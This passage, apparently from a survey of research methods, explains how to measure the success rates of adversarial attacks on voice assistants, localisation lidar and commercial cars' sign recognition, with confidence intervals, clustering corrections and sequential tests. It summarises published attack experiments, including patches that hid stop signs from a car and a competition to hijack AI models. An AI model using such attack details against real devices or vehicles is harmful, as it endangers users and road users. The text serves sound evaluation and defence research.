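A device may also do what the attacker wants by accident. Voice assistants sometimes wake up when nobody has said the wake word, and if this happens during an experiment, a harmless sound can pass for a successful attack.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues measured how common this is. They placed 11 smart speakers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, played them television shows, news and collections of recorded speech, and used light sensors to detect each activation. In 13 samples of 24 hours each, they found 197 passages that woke Microsoft's Cortana by mistake, 99 that woke an Echo listening for "Alexa", 16 that woke a Google Home and 8 that woke an Apple HomePod. For example, "a lesson" set off a device listening for "Alexa", and "a city" set off one listening for "Hey Siri". About six hours of environmental noise without speech woke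 none of them.

These counts depend on what the experimenters accept as a success. After a device wakes, the manufacturer's servers check the recording for the wake word again. Microsoft's servers accepted only 8 of the 197 passages that had woken Cortana. Researchers would have recorded 197 successes if they counted every passage that lit up the device, but only about 8 if they required the device to answer a question.

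An accidental activation is still unlikely during any one short sound. *When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) reports that the most easily triggered devices activated by mistake 0.40 times per hour of television on average. If the activations were spread evenly, a random ten-second clip would activate such a device about once in 900 plays. But researchers searching for an attack may try hundreds of signals. With 500 unrelated clips, the chance of at least one accidental activation is about 43%.

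Replaying the successful signal does not fully solve the problem, because accidents can be repeatable. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues replayed each passage ten times, and about 75% of the passages that had fooled the Amazon and Google speakers did so again at least four times. Dubois and colleagues found less consistency. They played each passage 12 times with most devices, and most of the mistaken activations appeared in under a quarter of the plays, but 21% of the Google Home Mini's activations appeared in more than three quarters of them.

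The studies' results probably differ in part because they counted activations differently. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues left out passages that failed on all ten replays, while Dubois and colleagues included activations that happened only once. Dubois and colleagues also ran the same tests in Boston and London and found little overlap between the passages that woke the devices in each city. They suggest that the devices in the two countries may use different recognition software, or that the acoustics of the test setups may have affected the results.

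To rule out chance, researchers need a baseline, such as playing the original song as many times as the attack. If the song alone wakes the device on six of ten plays, seven successes in ten with the hidden command are little evidence that the command did anything. The baseline matters most for short targets, such as a wake word, because a song is very unlikely to produce a twelve-word command with a phone number by chance.

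Supporters of the single success can reply that a sound that wakes a device by accident is still one an attacker can use. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues searched for such sounds by playing 50,000 English words in ten synthetic voices, and found 826 triggers. They suggest that an attacker could wake a speaker with one of these and then play an adversarial example. An accidental trigger therefore shows a weakness in the device, but it is not evidence that a particular method of computing attacks works.

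Accidental successes can do harm without an attacker. Thubron's *Google agrees to $68 million settlement in voice assistant eavesdropping lawsuit* reports on a case about private conversations that Google Assistant allegedly recorded after waking by mistake. Google denied wrongdoing. The settlement was still incomplete when the claims deadline arrived in August 2026, according to Weaver's *Google Assistant $68M settlement claim deadline is here* (2026). Newer systems make a similar mistake with whole sentences. According to flyingpenguin's *AudioHijack says there’s no cheap fix to Kermit exploit in Police AI*, a Utah police officer's body camera picked up a Disney film on a television, and the software that drafted the officer's report included the film's dialogue as fact.

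### Goals that allow no failures

Some attacks have to work continuously. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign may have to hide it in every image that the camera takes on the way, particularly since some commercial systems remember a sign once they have recognised it. If the attack works with probability p at each of n moments, and the moments are independent, then

all-of-n success = p^n

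With p = 0.9 and n = 20, the attack has only a 12% chance of hiding the sign in all 20 images. To have a 95% chance, it would have to work on 99.7% of images.

Independence is a poor assumption here as well, but this time it understates the attacker's success. Neighbouring images from a moving car look much alike, so successes and failures tend to come in streaks. In the extreme case, the patch works in every image on nine drives out of ten and in none on the tenth. It then works in 90% of all images and hides the sign for the whole approach on 90% of drives, compared with 12% if the images were independent. The success rate per image is the same in both cases, so researchers have to count complete drives.

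In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue that a single success is not a good measure of the real-world risk from a printed patch. They say a patch that fools a camera from one carefully chosen position may pose little danger, and that the risk depends on whether it keeps working as distance, angle and surroundings change. This argument is convincing when an attacker wants to hide a sign, but less convincing when the attacker wants a car to brake for a sign that does not exist, because a brief false detection might be enough.

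Even when an attack must work throughout a drive, the attacker may get many drives and need only one to succeed. A patch on a stop sign stays there while one car after another goes past. If it has a 12% chance of hiding the sign from each car for the whole approach, and the outcomes for different cars are independent, the chance that it does so for at least one of 20 cars is about 92%.

The same multiplication applies to attacks with several steps. If a song wakes a device on 90% of plays and the device then understands the command on half of those, the whole attack works on 45% of plays. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor criticises the idea that defence consists only of removing every weakness. The useful measures he lists include forcing an attacker to combine several weaknesses, and detecting a successful attack and limiting the damage. Requiring a spoken confirmation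 before a door unlocks is an example of the first, because an attacker who may need only one success must still succeed at every step.

### Possible, likely or reliable

A researcher who reports that an attack "works" may mean that it can succeed, that it is likely to succeed on a given try or within a certain number of tries, or that it succeeds reliably. These claims need different evidence.

One success is enough to show that an attack is possible, provided that a baseline makes an accident implausible and that others know the setup well enough to repeat the test. Readers still need the number of failures to judge how hard the success was to get. In a public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 AI models, and CAISI reported at least one success against each model. This shows that all 13 can be hijacked, but not which is safest.

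To claim that an attack is likely to work on a given try, experimenters must count both successes and failures. They should choose the signal before they start counting plays, since otherwise they may pick one that succeeded by luck. The rate also depends on the mix of good and bad rooms.

The most direct way to test whether an attack succeeds within a stated number of tries is to play it that many times in each of many rooms and count the rooms in which it worked at least once. Calculating the figure from a per-run rate is safe only if there is evidence that the rate is similar everywhere. The number of tries should be one that a real attacker could make before someone intervened. Unlike a claim that an attack is possible, a claim that it will probably succeed within five tries can be disproved, by finding that all five fail in most rooms.

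A reliable attack has to work well in each of the conditions it is meant for, because an average of 90% may include one room in ten where it never works. If the goal is to fool a system continuously, the evidence should be whole drives or conversations without a failure. Yakura and Sakuma's six strongest signals worked on every play through the loudspeaker and over the radio, which is good evidence of reliability in one meeting room with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone.

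## How much can ten or thirty runs show?

A signal that works on 80% of plays in the long run will succeed every time in about one in nine ten-play experiments, so ten successes out of ten don't prove a success rate of 100%. Ten or thirty runs give only a rough estimate of the long-run rate, and a confidence interval shows how rough it is.

*The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) defined confidence limits for a proportion as two values calculated from a sample. Across repeated samples, the true proportion lies between these limits in a stated percentage of cases, usually 95%. This percentage describes the procedure, although people often misread it as the chance that a particular interval contains the true proportion.

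### Why the textbook formula fails

For x successes in n runs, the measured rate is p̂ = x/n, and most textbooks give the 95% interval as

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. The formula assumes that measured rates follow a bell curve centered on the true rate, so that 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of it.

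With ten successes in ten runs, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this wrongly suggests certainty. The formula estimates the scatter from the measured rate, so its estimate is zero whenever all the runs succeed or all fail.

The formula can also fail when the true rate is far from 0% and 100%. Suppose a signal works on exactly half of all plays and is played ten times. The interval contains 50% only if between three and seven plays succeed, which happens in 89.1% of experiments, not 95%. With 12 plays, between four and eight must succeed, which happens in 85.4% of experiments. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) lists many such cases. For a true rate of 50%, the interval contains that rate in 95.1% of experiments with 17 plays, but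 in only 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. The jumps occur because the number of successes has to be a whole number.

Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in simulated language model tests of 3 to 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of an attack.

### Two better intervals

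Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, is the source of an interval that avoids the collapse. For every possible true rate p, it calculates the standard error from p itself and keeps p if the measured rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. With z = 1.96, Brown and colleagues write the result as

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) · √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

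For ten successes in 30 plays, the first term is 11.92/33.84, or 35%, and the second is 16 percentage points, so the interval runs from 19% to 51%. Its centre, 35%, is slightly closer to 50% than the measured rate of 33%.

Clopper and Pearson's 95% interval uses the exact probability of each number of successes instead of a bell curve. If x successes are observed, the lower limit is the success rate at which x or more would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would. For ten successes in ten plays, the lower limit solves p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 69%. Ten successes in ten plays therefore don't rule out a signal that fails on three plays in ten, which would get a perfect score about 3% of the time.

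The table compares the three methods. Park and Leemis give the figures for three successes in ten, and the others follow from the formulas.

| Successes | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% | 0% to 17% |
| 10 of 30 | 16% to 50% | 19% to 51% | 17% to 53% |
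| 28 of 30 | 84% to 102% | 79% to 98% | 78% to 99% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulators require exact intervals like this one for that reason. This guarantee makes the interval wider, and Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative". For 40 runs or fewer, they recommend Wilson's interval or a similar Bayesian one. Bowyer and colleagues also prefer Wilson's to the exact interval. For attacks, choosing between Wilson's and the exact interval matters much less than avoiding the textbook formula, because the two rarely differ by more than a few percentage points.

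In *Devil's Whisper*, two commands each worked on ten of 30 plays. Their true rates could be between about a fifth and about a half, so 30 plays are too few to tell whether they belong above or below a threshold of one third. The interval narrows slowly with more plays. By Wilson's formula, a measured rate of 50% has an interval of 24% to 76% with ten plays, 33% to 67% with 30 and 40% to 60% with 100.

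### When nothing works

A run of failures also leaves room for a successful attack. If a researcher only wants to say that the rate is no higher than some value, all of the 5% error can go on that side, and the upper bound after n failures is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a signal fails on all 20 plays, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 13.9%. A signal with that true rate would fail all 20 plays in 5% of experiments, yet an attacker who played it ten times would have a 78% chance of at least one success. By the same calculation, each of the five signals that failed on all ten plays in Protopopov's experiment could have a success rate of up to 26%.

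The bound is close to 3/n when n is large, so showing that an attack works on less than 1% of plays takes about 300 plays without a success. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, applies the same formula to robot failures. After 20 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 13.9%, and after 50 it could be as high as 5.8%. The survey also gives a lower limit of 83.2% for the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials. That limit allows a failure rate of up to 16.8%, rather than 13.9%, because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% for error at each end.

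### Comparing two small results

One version of Schönherr and colleagues' attack worked with 2 of 20 signals (10%) and another with 5 of 20 (25%). Chance could easily produce a gap this large. If the seven successes were distributed at random among the 40 signals, the split would be at least this uneven 41% of the time, which is a p-value of 0.41 on Fisher's exact test. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out chance. To reach that threshold when one version works with 2 of 20 signals, the other would have to work with at least 9.

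Bowyer and colleagues note that Fisher's test tends to be too cautious with small samples. They prefer a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. If the first version succeeds in 2 of 20 runs and the second in 5 of 20, this calculation gives an 88% probability that the second has the higher true rate. That is a reason to test both versions further, but an experimenter who always chose the version with more successes at that probability would be wrong about one time in eight.

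Testing both attacks on the same recordings can make a comparison more efficient. Gao and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for matched trials, which considers only the pairs with different outcomes. If one attack worked on the two recordings where the other worked and on three more, only those three pairs would count. Even if the attacks were equally effective, all three pairs would favor the same attack a quarter of the time, so the result would still be inconclusive.

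Small samples can reveal large differences. In *Devil's Whisper*, "play music" succeeded in 3 of 10 plays in July and 28 of 30 in October. The difference has a p-value of about 0.0002, so something other than luck almost certainly changed. Ten plays each of an attack and a harmless baseline can also be enough. If the baseline never succeeds, five successes for the attack give a p-value of 0.03, while four give 0.09.

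A large p-value does not show that two attacks are equally good. Gao and colleagues calculate that an experimenter needs about 356 independent trials of each attack to distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 70% with reasonable reliability.

### When 500 plays count as 91

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. Clustered runs, which share a signal, a room or a session, carry less information than the same number of independent runs.

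In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) altered 50 recordings of people reading aloud so that a recogniser built with the SpeechBrain toolkit would transcribe a different sentence, such as "Please open the door". They simulated a new room at every step of the computation to prepare the signals for playback.

In a simulated test with ten distortions per file, 86% of the transcripts matched this phrase exactly. The team then played each file ten times in a small office, with the loudspeaker 50 centimetres from the microphone. None of the transcripts matched, either for this phrase or for the three others they tried. The recogniser often picked up single words of the target, but the word error rate was still about 95%. (A rate slightly below 100% is no sign of success here. Signals made without any preparation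 for playback also achieved it, because some of the original sentences happened to resemble the target.)

The team suspected that the simulated rooms were too unlike the office, so they recomputed the signals for "Please open the door" with narrower ranges of reverberation time and compared five ranges in all. The range of 0.4 to 0.5 seconds gave a success rate of 8.40%, and the other four produced no exact match.

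With 50 files and ten plays of each, 8.40% is exactly 42 successes in 500 plays. Ettenhofer and colleagues report that two of the files succeeded every time, which accounts for 20 of the 42 successes. The other 48 files had 22 successes in 480 plays, a rate of 4.6%. So 8.40% is a poor description of almost any file. A file picked at random would probably work rarely or never, with a small chance of working very well.

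Knowing the result of one play therefore helps to predict the next play of the same file. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how much. It is 0 if plays of the same file are no more alike than plays of different files, and 1 if each file either always works or never does. With m plays per file, each play is correlated with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the overall rate by the design effect:

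design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 500 plays contain as much information about the attack as about 91 independent plays (500/5.5). Wilson's interval for the success rate widens from 6–11% to 4–16%.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for this experiment. The published figures do not show how the 22 other successes were distributed across files, but they limit the possibilities. The correlation would be about 0.43 if 22 files succeeded once each, and about 0.88 if all 22 successes came from three files, with nine, nine and four. The 500 plays therefore provide as much information as between 56 and 102 independent ones.

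Clustering can also make a difference between settings look more certain than it is. One setting had 42 successes in 500 plays and the other had none in 500, but the 42 successes came from between five and 24 of the 50 files. If only five files ever worked, the comparison by file is 5 of 50 against 0 of 50, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.06.

Playing the same files more often would not have helped much. At ρ = 0.5, even a thousand plays of each of the 50 files would give no more information than 100 independent plays, because the experiment would still include only 50 files. Playing 500 different files once each would give 500 independent plays. Computing more signals takes longer than replaying old ones, but the experimenter learns much more about how well the method works.

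For a question about one particular signal, the relevant sample is that signal's own ten plays, and variation between files does not matter. Those plays may still share conditions, such as a quiet hour or the same microphone position.

The design effect is also only an approximation. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions for language models, the usual correction still produced intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster worked well at every sample size they tried.

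All 500 plays took place in one office, so no formula can estimate from them how much the rate varies between offices. Gao and colleagues advise robot researchers to treat the task, the run or the site as the unit when they calculate uncertainty, and suggest that when sites differ a lot, testing more of them may be more useful than repeating the training. They count an episode of 1,000 steps as one trial. By the same reasoning, 500 video frames of one still scene are much closer to one observation than to 500.

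### The best of 500

Even independent plays can mislead if the experimenter uses them to choose which signal to report. Yakura and Sakuma computed their attacks in many small steps and tested 500 intermediate versions for each combination of music and target phrase. They played each version ten times, which took more than 18 hours in a quiet room per combination, so they tried only three phrases. They reported the version that altered the music least among those that worked on all ten plays through the loudspeaker and all ten over the radio.

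Testing many candidates is a sensible way to find a good signal, but the winner's score tends to be higher than its true success rate. Suppose there are 50 independent candidates, each with a true rate of 80%. The chance that a given candidate succeeds in all ten runs is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so about five will do so by luck. An experimenter who picks one of these will report a 100% success rate for a signal that fails one play in five on average.

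Requiring a perfect score by both routes is a much stricter test, because a signal with a rate of 80% would pass only about once in 87 attempts. But about six of 500 independent candidates with that rate would still pass.

Yakura and Sakuma's candidates were not independent, and their true success rates differed. Versions from neighbouring steps must have been very similar, and later ones generally altered the music more and came closer to the target phrase. Some may well have worked almost every time. But choosing the faintest version with a perfect score favours lucky ones, since a fainter signal usually needs more luck to score perfectly. The lower limits of 69% for ten successes in ten and 83% for 20 in 20 apply only when the experimenter chose the signal before those plays, so they are too high here.

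The remedy is to play the chosen signal again and report only the new runs. If its true success rate is 80%, it will probably succeed on about eight of ten new plays, and its chance of succeeding on all 30 of 30 is about 1 in 800. Yakura and Sakuma report no such test, though at the original experiment's pace of roughly 13 seconds per play, 30 more plays would have added six or seven minutes to the 18 hours.

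Ettenhofer and colleagues' 8.40% has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it is the best of five settings and they do not report repeating it. The two files that succeeded in all ten plays are harder to explain by luck. If every file had a true success rate of 8.4%, a given file would have less than a one in ten billion chance of succeeding ten times out of ten. Those two files must have been much better than the rest, although new plays might still have revealed an occasional failure.

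### Stopping early

An experimenter may also want to stop as soon as the result looks clear, but doing this informally increases the risk of a false result. Suppose a signal works on half of all plays, and the experimenter will conclude that it works more often than that after at least eight successes in ten plays. The chance of wrongly reaching that conclusion is 5.5%. If the experimenter instead plays the signal 20 times and requires at least 14 successes, the chance is 5.8%. But someone who checks after ten plays, and continues to 20 if there are fewer than eight successes, has two opportunities to be wrong, and the chance rises to 8.9%. Checking after every play would raise it further.

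*AnyRank* (2026), which proposes a way to rank robot control programs, warns of this effect and links it to p-hacking, the practice of analysing data in different ways until a result looks significant. It adds that tests on real robots often include too few trials for methods that rely on large samples.

Sequential tests allow early stopping by requiring stronger evidence at each check, to keep the total risk of a false result below a chosen limit. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces a sequential test for comparing a new robot program with an existing one. The experimenter sets a maximum number of trials, checks each result as it arrives, and can stop once the evidence clearly favours either program. Gao and colleagues describe a similar test that uses between 10 and 50 trials and saves up to 32% of them without becoming less reliable.

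Sequential tests can save more trials when experimenters record more detail than success or failure. In *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), they saved up to 50% of trials on real robots and up to 70% in simulation. The hardware comparisons needed a total of 260 to 286 trials per program when experimenters scored partial progress, compared with 376 to 426 when they recorded only success or failure. Experimenters could similarly score speech attacks by word error rate, although a lower rate does not always mean that more commands work.

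These methods should suit attacks played through a loudspeaker, where results also arrive one at a time. Saving trials matters less there, though, because a computer can play and record sounds all night, while a robot trial may require someone to put every object back in place. At 13 seconds per play, the 712 plays needed to tell 60% from 70% would take about two and a half hours.

An interval designed for a fixed number of runs is not valid if the results determine when the experiment stops. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot program that succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, for which one such method gives a lower bound of 64%. That bound holds only if the experimenters chose 50 trials beforehand, and not if they stopped at 50 because the rate had just reached 76%.

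## What counts as success against cameras, lidar and the vehicles that use them?

A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers the last 30 metres to a stop sign in a little over two seconds. In that time, a camera that takes 20 images per second photographs the sign about 45 times. If the sign has an adversarial patch on it, experimenters can count the images in which the software missed the sign, or they can treat the approach as one run and check whether the car reacted to the sign, so the same drive can produce very different success rates. For attacks on lidar, experimenters can also count the vehicles that the software detects where there are none, or measure the distance between a car's true and estimated positions.

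### Images that the software reads correctly without the attack

The simplest success rate for a hidden sign is the share of images in which the software misses it. However, software also misses ordinary signs, especially distant ones, and this rate credits those misses to the attack. Researchers can avoid the problem by counting only the images that the software reads correctly when there is no attack:

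attack success rate = (images read correctly without the attack but wrongly with it) / (images read correctly without the attack)

Suppose the software misses a plain sign in 20 of 100 images, and misses the patched sign in the same 20 and in 30 more. The simple rate is 50%. The restricted rate, which counts only the 80 images where the software detected the plain sign, is 30/80, or 37.5%. A blank sticker that had no effect would score 20% by the simple rate and zero by the restricted one.

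The formula requires two versions of each image. These are easy to produce in a simulation, but no two drives past a real sign yield identical images. Road experimenters therefore have to match images taken from similar positions, or show that the software reliably detects the plain sign in the same conditions.

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the same restriction to lidar. When they tried to hide vehicles from the software, they left out every vehicle it had already failed to detect without an attack.

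An attack that creates a false object needs the opposite check, because the software may also report nonexistent objects without an attack. A crude attack with false lidar points succeeded less than 5% of the time against most of the programs that combined camera and lidar data. It succeeded much more often against a program called EPNET, but nearly 40% of EPNET's detections were false even without an attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues believe explains the result.

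### One vehicle, many attempts

For their main experiment, Hallyburton and colleagues used recorded traffic scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset. For each vehicle, they simulated false lidar points in line with it, where the points would agree with the camera image. They varied the number of points from 2 to 200 and placed them between 10 metres in front of the vehicle and 30 metres behind it.

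A vehicle counted as "attackable" if at least one combination of number and distance worked. For all seven programs in this experiment, nearly 100% of vehicles between 15 and 40 metres away were attackable with a false object. This is an any-of-k success rate, where k is the number of combinations tried. It applies to an attacker who knows the best combination for each vehicle in advance, and one who has to guess would succeed less often.

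The experiment included over 75 million simulated attacks, but they all reused one set of recorded scenes and attacked each vehicle many times, so there were far fewer independent tests. With a real laser, the team placed false points at chosen distances behind a parked or moving car, but they did not fully demonstrate the attack with the laser itself moving.

A single attempt can also count as two successes, one for a false object and one for a missing object, so adding the two rates would count it twice. This can happen when a program matches each object in the camera image to exactly one object in the lidar data. If the program accepts the false points as the vehicle, it reports a vehicle in the wrong place and none in the right place. Hallyburton and colleagues call this a translation. In one example, a program used 20 false points instead of the 238 points of a real vehicle 25 metres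 away, and placed the vehicle several metres behind its true position.

An attack that succeeds against one sensor may fail against software that combines that sensor's data with another's. In their review of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against such software.

### Errors in metres

Many self-driving vehicles work out where they are by matching lidar scans to a map or to earlier scans. An attack on this process shifts the estimated position rather than hiding or creating an object, so researchers can measure its effect in metres.

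*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) aimed a laser at a moving robot vehicle and measured the position error in three localisation programs. One attack removed real points from the scan, and the other injected a false wall.

| Program | Points removed | False wall injected |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The paper's headline figure, an error of more than 4.2 metres for all three programs, holds only for the removal attack. Still, all six errors are large enough to matter. According to earlier work the paper cites, a car touches the lane line after drifting 0.29 metres on a local road or 0.74 metres on a highway.

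The paper does not state how many drives produced each figure. Each figure is a root-mean-square error, an average that gives large errors extra weight, based on the distance from the estimated path to the nearest point on the normal path. On a straight road, a car whose estimated position was ten metres behind its true one would therefore have an error of zero. This measure is reasonable for an attack meant to push a car out of its lane, but it would miss an error that made the car stop in the wrong place.

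An average error also doesn't show how often an attack works. In simulations at the most vulnerable locations, the false wall caused an average error of 2.95 metres in hdl_localization, with a spread of 5.13 metres. If the spread is a standard deviation, an attack that moved the position estimate by 12 metres on one run in four and had no effect on the others would produce roughly these figures.

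*D-SLAMSpoof*, a follow-up by Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), counted a trial as successful if the position error was at least 3 metres. It simulated lasers at 100 places along each of three courses. The new attack succeeded in 87.2% of trials on average, compared with 22.8% for the older false-wall attack.

The result depends on the threshold. All six errors in the table above exceed 0.74 metres, five exceed 3 metres, and only two exceed 5 metres, the threshold in another of the 2026 paper's tests. The two papers calculate the error somewhat differently, so this is only an illustration. A very low threshold would count ordinary inaccuracy as success, which is a risk of using the lane margins, though they may seem a more natural choice than 3 metres. At the least vulnerable locations in the 2025 simulations, hdl_localization had average errors of 0.28 to 0.39 metres whichever attack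 the team used, and much of that error would probably have been present without an attack.

The follow-up also reports a success rate of nearly 100% in an indoor physical test. The team recorded lidar data under attack, then ran each localisation program 100 times on each recording, with different random seeds. The rate therefore shows that the programs almost never coped with the recorded attacks, but not how often a new laser attack would succeed.

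Some researchers count at a lower level still, by the share of laser points that an attacker controls, but this share is a poor guide to the effect on the vehicle. According to Nagata and colleagues, the best injection attack in 2024 could alter 99% of the points within an angle of 83 degrees. In their own outdoor test, they could inject points into only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 layers, yet the position error reached several metres.

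### Patched signs and commercial cars

An error in the software affects other road users only if it changes what the vehicle or its driver does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which attacks that misled a detector more than 70% of the time could still fail to affect a complete driving system.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested this gap on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that use printed patches to hide a sign from detectors. Because the cars' software is secret, they computed each patch on two public detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO v5, and hoped it would also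 work on the cars.

One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both. The team tested six patches against each of these five functions, making 30 combinations. For each combination, they drove towards the sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. They tested only on sunny afternoons and checked the brightness with a light meter.

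The researchers counted a run as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Drivers need to see a stop sign displayed before the car reaches it, and a speed limit just after, because the cars displayed a new limit only once they had passed the sign. All the cars displayed the plain signs on every run, so poor recognition in general does not explain the missed signs. The researchers did not test whether any car would have failed to brake.

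| Car | Sign | Patches that worked, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 |
| 2 | Stop | 2 |
| 2 | Speed limit | 0 |
| 3 | Speed limit | 0 |
| 4 | Speed limit | 0 |

Two patches hid the stop sign from car 2 on all three runs, and the other 28 combinations never worked. The overall success rate was 2 in 30, or 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on software other than the detector used to compute the patch.

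Three of the four cars resisted every patch. Car 2 missed the stop sign with a third of the patches, or a sixth if its speed limit function is included, so the overall rate of 6.67% does not describe any of the cars. That rate also depends on which cars the team could borrow or rent. It would have been zero without car 2, and 17% if the team had tested only stop signs on the two cars that recognise them.

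Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. But this figure includes the sales of five brands, and they tested only four. They named the fifth as a decoy to keep the tested brands anonymous. By the paper's sales figures, the four tested brands had between 19% and 30% of the market, depending on which brand was the decoy. Even that range assumes that every model of a brand uses the same system.

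### Could three runs be enough?

The statistical uncertainty for a single combination can be calculated even though all three runs had the same result. The Clopper–Pearson interval extends from 29% to 100% for three successes and from 0% to 71% for three failures. The team argues that the calculation is impossible because the runs showed no variation, but that is true only of the textbook formula.

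The pattern as a whole is much stronger evidence. Car 2 made 21 runs towards a stop sign, three with the plain sign and 18 with patches. It missed the sign on six runs, which were all three runs with each of two patches. If the misses had fallen at random, the chance of their forming two complete sets of three would be about 1 in 2,600, so the two patches almost certainly caused them. The other combinations failed in all 84 of their runs. If each had a true success rate of 10% and the runs were independent, that would happen in about one in 7,000 such studies. A few of these combinations could still work fairly often, but most must work rarely or never.

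More runs would have been difficult. Someone had to change the signs by hand and drive back to the start each time, so three runs of each sign took over two hours per car. The team estimates that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely. Three runs were still an improvement on the earlier tests with commercial cars, in which the researchers confirmed they had tried each attack only once.

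The low success rate is unlikely to be the result of poorly reproduced attacks. None of the original teams had published its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks and tested them on the detectors used in the original papers. RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original paper), FTE 98.7% (98.8%) and SIB 84.5% (60.5%).

Those tests measured how well a patch fools the detector it was made for. When the team tried the patches on six other academic detectors, the average success rate was 39.1%. For FTE it was 35.7%, far below the 89.8% that the FTE paper reported for other detectors. Some of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% therefore appeared before any car was involved. The unit also changed, since studies of academic detectors generally count images, while the 6.67% is a share of whole approaches to a sign.

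### Signs that a car remembers

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars kept detected signs in memory. To test this, they parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still behaved as if the sign were there after 60 seconds. Car 1 did not, even after only 20 seconds. Software that only tracks an object from image to image usually drops it within about three seconds.

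If the car has such a memory, a patch that hides a sign must work whenever the car could recognise the sign, because one recognition is enough to store it. For the same reason, a patch that imitates a sign has to work only once. An attack that succeeds in every image during the first half of the approach and in none during the second half has a success rate of 50% per image, but it would fail if the aim were to hide a sign and succeed if the aim were to fake one.

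The team turned this into two new measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for attacks that make a sign appear. They divide the distance at which the software normally detects the sign, d, into n stretches and measure the share of images in which the attack succeeds in each, f₁ to fₙ. If the car travels at speed v and needs to see a sign for a time t to remember it, it has m = d/(v·t) chances to do so. Then

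SysHA = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − ((1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₙ))^(m/n)

These are the all-of-n and any-of-k formulas with a success rate that changes along the road. With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, an attack would hide a sign on 3% of approaches, because all five attempts must succeed, and fake one on 97%, because a single success is enough.

Applied to printed patches, in outdoor tests with the detectors for which the patches were made, the hiding formula gave these results:

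| Attack | Average over all stretches | Weakest 5-metre stretch | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

An average success rate misleads when results vary with distance, as they did for RP2. The attack hid the sign from the detector in practically every image taken from beyond 20 metres, but the detector recognised the sign in nine out of ten images taken from 5 to 10 metres away.

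The new rates are estimates for a hypothetical car, and they depend heavily on t, the time the car needs to remember a sign, which outsiders do not know. The team averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds. At 30 miles per hour and a detection distance of 30 metres, the formula gives RP2 a 15% chance of hiding the sign on each approach if t is one second, but only 2% if t is half a second. The formula also treats the chances as independent, which probably makes hiding a sign look harder than it is and faking one look easier.

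Against the six other detectors, the average SysHA was 12.6%, closer to the 6.67% for commercial cars. Oddly, RP2 scored higher there (14.5%) than on the detector it was made for (6.6%). The published rates for each stretch suggest why. If all six detectors had matched the average rates, RP2 would have scored slightly less than 6.6%, so the average must conceal large differences, as it did for the cars, with RP2 fooling one or two detectors very well and the others hardly at all.

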